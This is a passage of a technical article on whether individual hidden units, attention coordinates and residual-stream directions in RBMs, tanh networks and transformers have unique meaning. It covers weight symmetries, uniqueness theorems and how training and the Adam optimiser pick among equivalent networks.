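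The interpretation "this unit detects a run of equal states about this long" therefore passes the retraining test, but "this unit detects what happens near position 68" does not. With several hidden units, the peaks spread out to cover the ring. If training continues long after the fit has stopped improving, the peaks keep their shape but drift around the ring, so even a single training run gives different positions at different times. Below a minimum amount of data, the weights mostly fit noise and have no meaningful peaks.

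The single-unit machine has one hidden unit with far more than three connections, so its distribution determines its weights up to a flip, and non-identifiability does not explain its failure. A machine with a peak at position 20 has a different distribution from one with a peak at 68, but both approximate the data equally well, and neither is exact. Uniqueness theorems do not rule out this ambiguity, because they assume that the data come from the model.

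### Proteins, repeatability and sparsity

Biologists have good reason to want individual features. In *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data* (2019), Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson trained RBMs on sequences from 20 protein families. They reported detailed results for two short protein domains, Kunitz and WW, and for Hsp70, a long protein that helps other proteins fold. Many of the learned features correspond to aspects of protein structure, such as contacts between distant parts of the chain, α-helices and β-sheets. They also benchmarked the method on synthetic lattice proteins.

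Agreement with known protein structure is evidence independent of the fit, so it helps answer the argument from non-identifiability. The training data contain only sequences, and the machine could fit them without any hidden unit matching a contact in the folded protein. A match is therefore a reason to treat that unit as meaningful, even if other weights would fit equally well. It doesn't support the units in the same machine that match nothing known, which are the ones a biologist would hope to learn something new from.

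For those units, repeatability matters more. The study of short protein segments in the previous section found one-to-one matches between runs only in very small machines. It compared whole hidden units, which is a stricter test than comparing fit or learned couplings, because runs can agree on either of those while their hidden units differ.

Sparse weights make hidden units easier to describe, but it matters how the weights became sparse. Díaz-Faloh and Mulet also trained networks after removing up to 80% of the connections at random, and these still produced good digits with only a slight loss of quality. With 80% removed, each hidden unit kept about 157 of its 784 connections on average, and training had no influence on which ones.

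In such a network, a missing connection between a hidden unit and a pixel gives no information about digits. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights lets the data influence which weights become zero, but the preference for sparse units may come mostly from the penalty, as in the four-unit example.

### When one machine's hidden unit must appear in another

A test that we could apply to a single hidden unit without retraining would be useful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer a candidate in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observed variables but explain those variables with different hidden ones. They ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whichever hidden variable Bob has chosen.

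When the observed variables are divided into two parts, X₁ and X₂, a hidden variable satisfies *mediation* if the parts are independent given its value. It satisfies *redundancy* if each part alone determines its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, since measuring any large region reveals it and separate regions are independent given it.

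If Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, then Bob's determines Alice's. This holds approximately when the redundancy is imperfect. Suppose that each part of the data, X₁ and X₂, leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so X₁ can add at most ε bits of information about Alice's variable, the most that X₂ leaves uncertain. Once X₁ is also known, at most another ε bits of uncertainty remain. Bob's variable therefore leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

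The converse is also true: natural latents are the only mediators with a guaranteed translation. Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since the two parts are trivially independent once we know one of them. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's under either choice only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

In an RBM, the hidden layer as a whole always satisfies mediation, because the visible units are independent given the hidden states. A single hidden unit therefore only has to pass the redundancy test. If it does, the hidden layer of every RBM with the same visible distribution must contain that unit's information. The table shows that the small machine from the first section fails this test, and it fails in the way the converse predicts. The rival machine has a hidden unit that is nearly a copy of the first visible unit, just as Bob chose X₁.

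| Machine with one hidden unit | Uncertainty about the hidden unit (bits) | Left after seeing the first half of the visible units | Left after seeing the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two visible units, "both on" | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Two visible units, copy of the first | 0.91 | less than 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 10 visible ±1 units, all weights 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 visible ±1 units, all weights 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
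| 100 visible ±1 units, all weights 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the last two machines, either half of the visible units nearly determines the hidden unit, so any other machine with the same distribution must determine it to within 0.14 bits. A hidden unit in a machine with finite weights can't pass the test perfectly unless it never changes state, because every combination of visible states has some probability. But it can come close if it has strong connections or a great many weak ones.

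The guarantee also holds despite small differences between distributions, which were a problem for the uniqueness theorem. Wentworth and Lorell require mediation to hold only approximately. If Bob's machine has a slightly different visible distribution from Alice's, the 2ε bound grows by no more than the KL divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's, in bits. This divergence is tiny for near-equivalent machines like those in the previous section.

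However, the test is very demanding. A hidden unit that responds to a small detail in one corner of an image will fail if one part of the data contains the whole corner. Dividing the corner's pixels between the two parts may help, and in an RBM we can choose any division, but if the detail involves only a few pixels, the unit may fail under every division. Such a unit could still have unique weights among RBMs of the same size. Wentworth and Lorell's criterion protects against every possible rival explanation, including a plain copy of half the data, and most of these are not RBMs that anyone would train.

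Even a unit that passes may have no counterpart in another machine, because the guarantee applies to the hidden layer as a whole. In Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski's network, for example, two groups of visible units had to agree on one of four messages. Either group is enough to identify the message, and in a well-trained network the message determines the states of both hidden units, so both come close to being natural latents. But the hidden units can divide the messages differently from run to run. A unit from one run may therefore have no match in the next, where working out its state requires both hidden units.

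## Which weight changes leave a deep network's behaviour unchanged

Unlike an RBM, which models a distribution, a feedforward network computes a function, turning an input into an output layer by layer. Each neuron's value, or activation, can be calculated exactly from the input and the weights without summing over hidden states, so there is no doubt about what a neuron does in a given network. The invariance test is now whether neurons respond to the same things in networks that have different weights but give the same output for every possible input.

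An online notebook, *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), gives a reason to expect that a network's behaviour does not determine what its individual hidden units represent. In a network without any nonlinearity, the hidden layer computes Z = uX and the output is Y = vZ. For any invertible matrix r, replacing the weights u and v with ru and vr⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the hidden values to rZ. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis. The notebook's suggestion that something similar happens in nonlinear networks is only a hunch. If it does, one network might have a unit that represents "Nonna Anna's face" while an equivalent network has no such unit, and which of the two training produced would be a matter of luck.

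### Uniqueness theorems for tanh networks

A nonlinearity makes this kind of rotation impossible. Suppose two neurons have inputs z₁ and z₂ and apply the activation function σ. After a rotation, one of them would compute σ(z₁cos θ + z₂sin θ). The next layer could compensate only if this were a weighted sum of σ(z₁) and σ(z₂), in which the effect of changing z₁ doesn't depend on z₂. But unless σ is a straight line, the effect of changing z₁ on the rotated neuron does depend on z₂.

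This argument does not rule out that an unrelated set of neurons could compute the same function. Sussmann settled the question in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons (tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1). Such a network outputs s + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where wᵢ are the incoming weights, bᵢ the biases and aᵢ the outgoing weights. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) restate his conditions in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*. No neuron may have incoming or outgoing weights that are all zero, and no two neurons may have the same incoming weights and bias, even after a change of sign. If two networks meet these conditions and compute the same function, they have the same number of neurons and differ only by renumbering and sign changes. A sign change reverses all of a neuron's weights and its bias, which leaves the output unchanged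 because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). A network with n neurons that meets the conditions therefore has exactly 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, show why this works for a network with a single input t. If t may be complex, tanh(wt + b) becomes infinite at the points t = (−b + iπ(m + ½))/w, for each integer m. These points have real part −b/w and are spaced π/|w| apart, so they determine w and b up to a common sign. Several neurons may share some of these points, but among those that do, the neuron with the largest |w| has the points closest to the real line. Only a neuron with the same w and b, up to a common sign, could cancel them. If two networks compute the same function, their difference is zero everywhere, so every neuron in the first must have such a partner in the second.

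This result has no limit on the number of neurons, whereas the RBM theorem covered at most (n − 1)/2 hidden units for n visible ones. A function on continuous inputs has infinitely many values to match, compared with the finitely many probabilities in a distribution over n binary units. Bioli and colleagues add that the two networks need only agree on some small open region of inputs. Agreement on a finite training set is a much weaker condition, and Vlačić and Bölcskei note that it can only increase the number of networks that match.

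Fefferman extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1994, under rather special conditions. Each neuron had to connect to every neuron in the next layer, and the biases within a layer had to be nonzero and all different. For any two neurons in a layer, the ratio of their weights from the same source could not equal a fraction of whole numbers with a denominator of up to 100 times the square of the layer's width. Vlačić and Bölcskei removed these conditions. Their theorem requires only that every neuron contributes to the output and that no two neurons with the same sources have the same weights and bias up to sign, and it allows connections that skip layers.

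They also show that the theorem fails for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, and for other activations made of straight pieces. A clipped ReLU, which also stops rising at 1, satisfies ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1), so two neurons can replace one without changing the output. Uniqueness also fails in ordinary ReLU networks for another reason. The first layer's activations are never negative, so a second-layer neuron with positive weights and a positive bias always receives a positive input and passes it on unchanged. Two such neurons can be mixed slightly, as in the linear network above, and the output stays the same if the next layer compensates. These exceptions occupy a positive volume of parameter space, so a uniqueness theorem for deep ReLU networks has to exclude more than a few special cases.

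### Redundant neurons

Tanh networks also have continuous families of equivalent weights when they have more neurons than they need. Suppose a network with one input and two tanh neurons computes 2tanh(x), for which one neuron would be enough. Some of the possible settings are:

| First neuron | Second neuron | What is free |
|---|---|---|
| a·tanh(x) | (2 − a)·tanh(x) | a |
| a·tanh(x) | (a − 2)·tanh(−x) | a |
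| 2tanh(x) | 0·tanh(wx + b) | w and b |
| 2tanh(x) | a·tanh(b), cancelled by the output bias | a and b |

In the third row, the second neuron might have w = 50 and b = −50. Its activation jumps from about −1 to about 1 near x = 1, and an analyst could accurately call it a detector for x > 1. But the neuron has no effect on the output, so an equivalent network could have a detector for x > 7 in its place.

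*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes all the equivalent parameter settings of such networks. If at least one neuron is redundant, a path of straight segments connects any two equivalent settings, even two that differ only in the order of their neurons. The function stays the same all along the path, and seven segments are enough if at least half of the neurons are redundant.

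The same description shows that every equivalent setting has at least one copy, up to sign, of each neuron that the function needs. In the example, some neuron always computes tanh(x) or −tanh(x). Redundancy allows arbitrary extra neurons without removing the necessary ones. By contrast, the small RBM with two visible units had an equivalent with no "both on" unit.

Networks with redundant neurons have zero volume in parameter space, but Farrugia-Roberts warns that they may matter in practice, because training does not pick weights at random and may favour simple solutions. Neurons can also be almost interchangeable without being redundant. For small inputs tanh(t) is close to t, so a layer with small weights is nearly linear. For example, a network might have two inputs between −1 and 1, two tanh neurons with incoming weights (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and an output for each neuron equal to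 ten times its activation. Rotating the incoming weights by 45° and undoing the rotation in the outgoing weights changes no output by more than about 0.003. But the neurons, which each responded to a single input before the rotation, now respond to the sum and difference of the inputs.

Bioli and colleagues prove that if a sequence of networks approaches the function of a network without redundant neurons, and all have the same number of neurons, their parameters stay bounded. Together with Sussmann's theorem, this means that the parameters must approach those of the target network, up to renumbering and sign changes. However, their theorem does not establish how close two functions must be for their neurons to be similar, and in the example above a difference of 0.003 is not close enough.

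### Neurons in a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back. The neurons are in the MLP layers. Each one takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, applies an activation function and adds its output to the stream through its outgoing weights. Attention layers move information between tokens.

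Many transformers use the GELU activation, tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number c gives ct·Φ(ct). This is a multiple of tΦ(t) only if c = 1, so the neuron cannot be rescaled. Reversing the sign of the input doesn't work either, though it comes close, because

GELU(t) − GELU(−t) = t.

The same identity holds for the softplus function log(1 + eᵗ), and it makes flips possible in an RBM because the visible biases can absorb the extra term t. An MLP layer has no adjustable linear part to absorb it, so unless the extra terms of several neurons happen to cancel, the neurons can only be renumbered.

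ReLU neurons can also be rescaled, since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for positive c. We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output. The neuron's activations become ten times as large, but it is still active on the same inputs, and the inputs that activate it most strongly are the same as before. A neuron with an activation of 50 therefore does not necessarily matter more than one with an activation of 5.

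Llama and many later models use SwiGLU neurons, which have two sets of incoming weights, the "gate" weights g and the "up" weights u. For a stream vector x, the activation is SiLU(g·x)·(u·x), where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the neuron writes to the stream through its "down" weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying the up weights by a nonzero constant and dividing the down weights by it leaves the neuron's output unchanged, provided the gate weights stay fixed. The constant may be negative, so multiplying by −1 changes the sign of every activation without changing the output.

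Suppose a SwiGLU neuron has g·x = 2 for two inputs, but u·x = 3 for the first and −3 for the second. Its activations are 5.28 and −5.28. Negating u and the neuron's down weights gives an equivalent network in which the activations are −5.28 and 5.28. Someone who looks only at the inputs with the highest activations would see the first input in one network and the second in the other. An interpretation of the neuron therefore has to cover both its most positive and its most negative activations, or else refer to the down weights.

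Rotating the activations of an MLP layer does not give an equivalent network with the same architecture. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to make models easier to store at low precision, points out that the down weights can undo such a rotation but that the weights alone cannot produce it. The rotation would have to be an extra step after the activation function.

### Attention and the residual stream

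Attention is different because some of its weight matrices multiply each other directly. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector xQ and a key vector xK for every token, where x is the token's stream vector, written as a row, and Q and K are weight matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, their score, controls how much the first token takes from the second. For tokens m and n, it is

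(xₘQ)(xₙK)ᵀ = xₘ(QKᵀ)xₙᵀ.

Attention scores depend on the queries Q and keys K only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix U, replacing Q by QU and K by K(U⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. For example, the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 3) have a score of 5. If we add the second coordinate of every query to its first, and subtract the first coordinate of every key from its second, they become (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the score is still 5. So there is no reason to assign meaning to a single coordinate of a query.

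The same freedom exists in the matrices that produce a head's output. The head multiplies stream vectors by a value matrix V, averages the results with weights that depend on the scores, and multiplies the average by an output matrix O. Replacing V by VU and O by U⁻¹O leaves the head's output unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists these two freedoms and the renumbering of heads. Tran, Bui and colleagues explain in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that, by an earlier theorem, an attention layer has no others if its matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QKᵀ. A whole head can therefore have a stable meaning even though its internal coordinates cannot.

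Many models now use rotary position embeddings, which reduce the freedom of queries and keys. They pair up the coordinates of each query and key and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score then contains a rotation between Q and Kᵀ, and U cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that the only remaining freedom is to rotate and rescale each pair separately. For vectors of length 128, this leaves 128 free numbers out of 16,384. Each pair's contribution to the score is fixed, so a pair has a meaning of its own, though a single coordinate still does not. Rotary embeddings don't affect the freedom of V and O.

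Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reach the same result for attention and count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. This fits a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and vectors of length 64, since 144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648. In their tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, weight changes that the theory allows preserved the outputs to machine precision, and other changes caused large errors. Models where several query heads share one set of keys and values have fewer redundant dimensions, because all the heads in a group have to change together.

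Rescaling alone can make some measures of importance misleading. If we multiply a head's query weights by 10 and divide its key weights by 10, the function stays the same, but the gradient of the query weights shrinks and that of the key weights grows. *Same Function, Different Gradients* concludes that ranking heads by gradient size may therefore give a different order after rescaling.

We can rotate a model's residual stream without changing the model's behaviour if we rotate every matrix that writes to the stream and apply the opposite rotation to every matrix that reads from it. *ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains depend on the axes, so we first fold them into the weights that read the result and set them to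 1. RMSNorm then only divides the vector by a number that depends on its length, which a rotation preserves. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the rotation has about 8.4 million free angles.

Wang and Wang build the group for the whole model from separate groups for each layer, which leaves this rotation out. Tran and colleagues note that the symmetry requires a reparameterisation in models that use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Once the gains and biases are folded into the weights, any rotation that leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged still works, because it doesn't change the average.

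The table lists these results. A "yes" means that the coordinate passes the invariance test. The coordinate may still lack a short description, since a neuron can be both unique and polysemantic.

| Part of the transformer | Changes that preserve the function | Can a single coordinate carry meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| GELU neuron | Renumbering | Yes, including its sign and size |
| ReLU neuron | Renumbering, positive rescaling | Yes, apart from its size |
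| SwiGLU neuron | Renumbering, rescaling of up and down weights by any nonzero number | Yes, apart from its size and sign |
| Queries and keys, without rotary embeddings | Any invertible matrix within a head | No, only the score is fixed |
| Queries and keys, with rotary embeddings | Rotation and rescaling of each pair of coordinates | No, but a pair can |
| Values | Any invertible matrix within a head | No, only the product VO is fixed |
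| Residual stream | One rotation for the whole model, after folding in the gains | No, but a direction can if the weights pick it out |

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change any neuron's activation, because the neuron's incoming weights rotate with the stream and its weighted sum stays the same for every input. The angle between two directions in the stream, such as one neuron's outgoing weights and another's incoming weights, also stays the same. The hunch in the notebook about rotations is therefore right for the stream and the vectors inside attention heads, but wrong for the neurons, which it was mainly about.

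Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across all the layers of a deep model, so some equivalent transformers may be missing from the table. Training can also single out an axis, as the architecture can, even in the residual stream.

### Activation functions and interpretability

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to connect these symmetries with interpretability. For each activation function σ, they looked for all invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, so that the next layer can compensate for A. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. For ReLU, the only matrices that qualify are those that renumber the units and rescale them by positive numbers. For a bell-shaped activation, renumbering and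 sign changes qualify, and for powers such as t³, renumbering and rescaling by any nonzero number qualify.

For the logistic sigmoid, Godfrey and colleagues list only renumbering the neurons, although sigmoid neurons can also change sign. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), reversing the signs of a neuron's weights adds a constant, which the next layer's bias can absorb. Their definition does not allow for constants, so their method finds only symmetries that act on a whole layer through matrices and establishes less than Sussmann's theorem does.

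Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the ReLU group determines the neuron axes. Each member of the group maps every axis to an axis, and no other finite set of directions has this property, except the same axes with their signs reversed. The axes of a ReLU layer are therefore a privileged basis, meaning one determined by the architecture. They suggest that this might justify the common practice of interpreting individual neurons.

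Their first experiment used a small image classifier with an accuracy of about 87%. They transformed the input to one layer's activation function, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. Accuracy fell much less after a random transformation from the ReLU group than after a random rotation, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, they connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. When the connection could only renumber and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at most layers. An unrestricted linear connection nearly matched the original accuracy, so the symmetries of ReLU did not explain all the differences between the networks.

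The interpretability experiment used network dissection, which checks whether a unit's activations in an image line up with a labelled concept. Bau and colleagues had earlier found that fewer units match a concept after the layer is rotated. Godfrey and colleagues repeated this test on three image models. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the layer in question, the number of interpretable units fell as they rotated the layer away from the neuron axes. The number did not fall in a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, and it rose in a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there.

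*Symmetries of Neural Networks* says the conclusion about interpreting neurons "sounds exactly backwards", but concedes that the findings call for another look. The experiment answers part of the objection. If interpretable neurons were only a matter of luck, a rotation should do no more harm with the ReLU than without it. However, the experiment covered only three models, and the two without the activation function had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. Network dissection also counts only concepts on a fixed list. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores the effects of training, such as penalties on large weights, which can break a symmetry of the architecture.

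### What equal predictions imply

The results so far compare networks with the same architecture. A much more general theorem covers the last layer of a language model or classifier. These models turn an input x into a final representation f(x), a vector with M coordinates, and have another vector g(y) for each possible output y, such as the next token. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

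The proof is short. For two outputs y and z, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)·(g(y) − g(z)), because the normalising sum cancels. If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ makes the same predictions, then

f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(z)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(z)).

If the differences for M pairs of outputs are linearly independent in both models, they give M linear equations with the same coefficients for every input. Solving these equations gives f′(x) = Af(x) for a fixed matrix A. This requires at least M + 1 outputs, a condition that is easy to meet in a language model. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and representations with at most 1,600 coordinates.

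The theorem does not depend on how either model computes its representation, so it also applies when the two networks differ in depth or activation function. But a linear map can mix all the coordinates, so single coordinates and angles may differ between the models. For example, two inputs with the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model may have (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the other, which changes the angle between them from 90° to 45°. However, if a weighted sum of the coordinates tracks a property in one model, such as whether a sentence is in French, some weighted sum tracks it equally well in the other.

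It also doesn't cover the neurons and representations in earlier layers. Two models might compute the same final representation in different ways. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### What nearly equal predictions leave open

Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues show that the guarantee no longer holds when predictions differ even slightly. They construct pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, but no linear map relates their final representations.

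A small version has four outputs and a two-dimensional representation. The first model places the output vectors for cat, dog, car and truck in that order around a circle, a quarter-turn apart. The second uses the order cat, car, dog, truck. In both models, the output vectors have length ρ = 10, and the representation of a picture has length 1 and points toward the output vector of the right answer. Each model gives the right answer a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is only 0.00045 nats. But a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles in the first model, while no line does in the second, because cat and dog are on opposite sides of the circle, as are car and truck. An "animal" direction found in the first model can therefore be missing from a nearly equivalent one.

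The two models differ only in the probabilities they assign to wrong answers. Given a picture of a cat, the first assigns "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "car", and the second does the reverse. The proof of the linear theorem relies on such ratios, but they barely affect the KL divergence, which weights each answer by its probability. Longer output vectors make the wrong answers even less likely. In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between the best-matching directions in the two representations stayed at about 0.001. The same construction shows that two classifiers can both have almost no training error and still have unrelated representations.

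They found a similar reordering in practice when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using final representations with only two coordinates. In one model, the truck images were between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they were between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the average correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the models did not make nearly equal predictions (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats). Two coordinates are also very few for ten classes, and models with more might be less likely to differ in this way.

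A stricter comparison of predictions can guarantee that two models have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the difference between the models' log-probabilities varies across inputs and outputs, so that unlikely answers count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates in the representation and a dissimilarity of 0 means that the representations match. The bound is useful only when it is below 1. With two coordinates, ε must be less than 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. With the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, ε would have to be less than 0.00065. The actual requirement may be looser, since in simulations the two measures rose and fell together even where the bound was useless.

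## How training picks one network from many equivalent ones

Training starts from random weights and follows an update rule, and both can make some of the equivalent weight settings more likely than others. The same unit or axis might therefore appear in every trained network, even though equivalent networks without it exist.

### Starting weights and the scale of a neuron

In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If two neurons in a layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical after every step, so together they can never do more than one neuron with doubled outgoing weights. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights all start at zero, its gradient is zero and its weights never change, a more extreme case that appears in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks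 with the Square Loss* (2020).

Random starting weights lead training to one of the equivalent networks. If a task needs one neuron for left edges and one for right edges, small differences in these weights determine which neuron detects which edge. Swapping the two neurons' starting weights would swap the trained neurons and change nothing else, so this assignment is harmless. The starting weights matter more when the possible solutions contain different units, as in Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski's network with its 24 possible codes, because they then help determine what the units represent.

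Training also selects a scale for each ReLU neuron, although the function leaves it free. Let w be the neuron's incoming weights and a its outgoing weight to a single output. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous process called gradient flow, in which

da/dt = D·w and dw/dt = aD.

The vector D depends on the network's errors on the inputs that activate the neuron. Both |w|² and a² change at the rate 2aD·w, so their difference |w|² − a² stays constant. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) derives this law for networks with one hidden layer, and *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives a version for each hidden neuron in deeper networks.

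Rescaling a neuron preserves the product of its incoming and outgoing norms but changes the difference of their squares, so only one setting in each family of rescaled copies satisfies the conservation law. For example, if the norms start at 4 and 1, the difference of their squares stays at 15. If training raises their product from 4 to 20, the norms must become 5.37 and 3.72. When all the weights start small, the difference of squares is also small, and the norms end up nearly equal.

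Real gradient descent takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) tested a related law for whole layers on a ReLU network with three weight matrices. The network started with small weights whose squares added up to roughly the same total in each matrix. After 10,000 steps, the totals were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68.

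Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, removes what remains of the initial difference. With a penalty of (μ/2)(|w|² + a²), the difference shrinks as exp(−2μt). *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) points out that, for a fixed product of the incoming and outgoing norms, the sum of their squares is smallest when the norms are equal. For example, norms of 4 and 1 have the same product as norms of 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 17 rather than 8. Equalizing the norms makes the sizes of different neurons' activations less arbitrary but does not affect which inputs activate a ReLU neuron.

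Attention heads have more freedom. Unless the model uses rotary embeddings, the queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the attention scores, as long as the keys are multiplied by its inverse transpose. Gradient flow alone conserves QᵀQ − KᵀK, where Q and K are the query and key weight matrices, but weight decay drives this difference to zero. If Q and K have full rank, only rotations and reflections then remain. These don't change the sum of squared weights, so weight decay cannot determine the axes of a query.

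### Why Adam can favour certain axes

If we rotate the starting weights in a way that leaves the loss unchanged, the whole gradient descent run rotates with them. The trained axes therefore depend on the random start, and gradient descent does not favor the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights.

Adam, a widely used optimiser for language models, takes steps that depend on the choice of coordinate axes. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of this average. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), gradient descent moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam's first step is equally long along both. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies entirely along one of them, Adam's first step follows the gradient, about 27° from its previous direction. Singh (2026), in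 *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, notes that Adam behaves the same after reordering coordinates or reversing their signs, but not after a general rotation.

To measure the effect, Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in a pair started out computing the same function, but one had rotated copies of the other's queries and keys. Both then saw the same data in the same order. With gradient descent, the models stayed equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam, their outputs differed from the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as those of a pair whose weights differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%, so Adam had led them to different attention scores, not just to different axes for the same scores.

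Adam's uneven step sizes also have effects that don't come from its dependence on the axes. In another experiment, Singh used several optimisers to reconstruct a simple 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. Adam's relative error was 0.57, compared with 0.20 for a version that uses one step size for all coordinates. An intermediate version, which keeps some uneven step sizes but does not depend on the choice of axes, had an error of 0.46. Adam's dependence on the axes therefore accounted for only about 30% of the gap between the first two.

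The same dependence appears when we rotate the data instead of the weights. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) shows that Adam can learn a better decision boundary than gradient descent on unrotated data but a worse one after even a small rotation. In the experiments in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026), rotations changed the results for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but not for gradient descent with momentum and an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

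### Outliers in the residual stream

The residual stream is a good place to look for this effect because the architecture has little or no preference among its axes. Yet in large transformers, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why these large values are concentrated in single coordinates instead of spread over many in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had outliers.

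They measured this with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates, after subtracting their mean, divided by the square of their average second power. If the model's features point in random directions, the coordinates should look Gaussian, which gives a kurtosis of 3. A few large coordinates raise it sharply. Adding one coordinate of 30 to 1,279 Gaussian ones with a typical size of 1, for example, gives a kurtosis of about 220. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

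Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that doesn't. They also tested whether the outliers arise because computers add numbers more accurately when large and small features occupy different coordinates, but rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss.

In their most informative experiment, Elhage and colleagues inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers before training. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but its values had heavy tails again when rotated into the coordinates that the layers used. In a second model, each layer had its own rotation, and the tails almost disappeared in the layers' coordinates too. Both models performed as well as the original. The outliers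 therefore follow the coordinates of the weights, and they become large only when many layers share those coordinates. Adam was the most plausible remaining cause, but they had not trained a model without it.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model of children's stories with two different optimisers. Under Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the model's activations rose above 100. Under gradient descent with momentum, it stayed near zero, even after the model reached the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps. This is direct evidence that the optimiser matters, although it comes from one small model and the two runs differed greatly in length.

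Outlier values alone are a poor reason to think that a coordinate represents something important. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make networks easier to store at low precision, cites evidence that rotating the training coordinates removes the outliers without hurting performance. It concludes that their extreme size is mostly a by-product of the optimiser.

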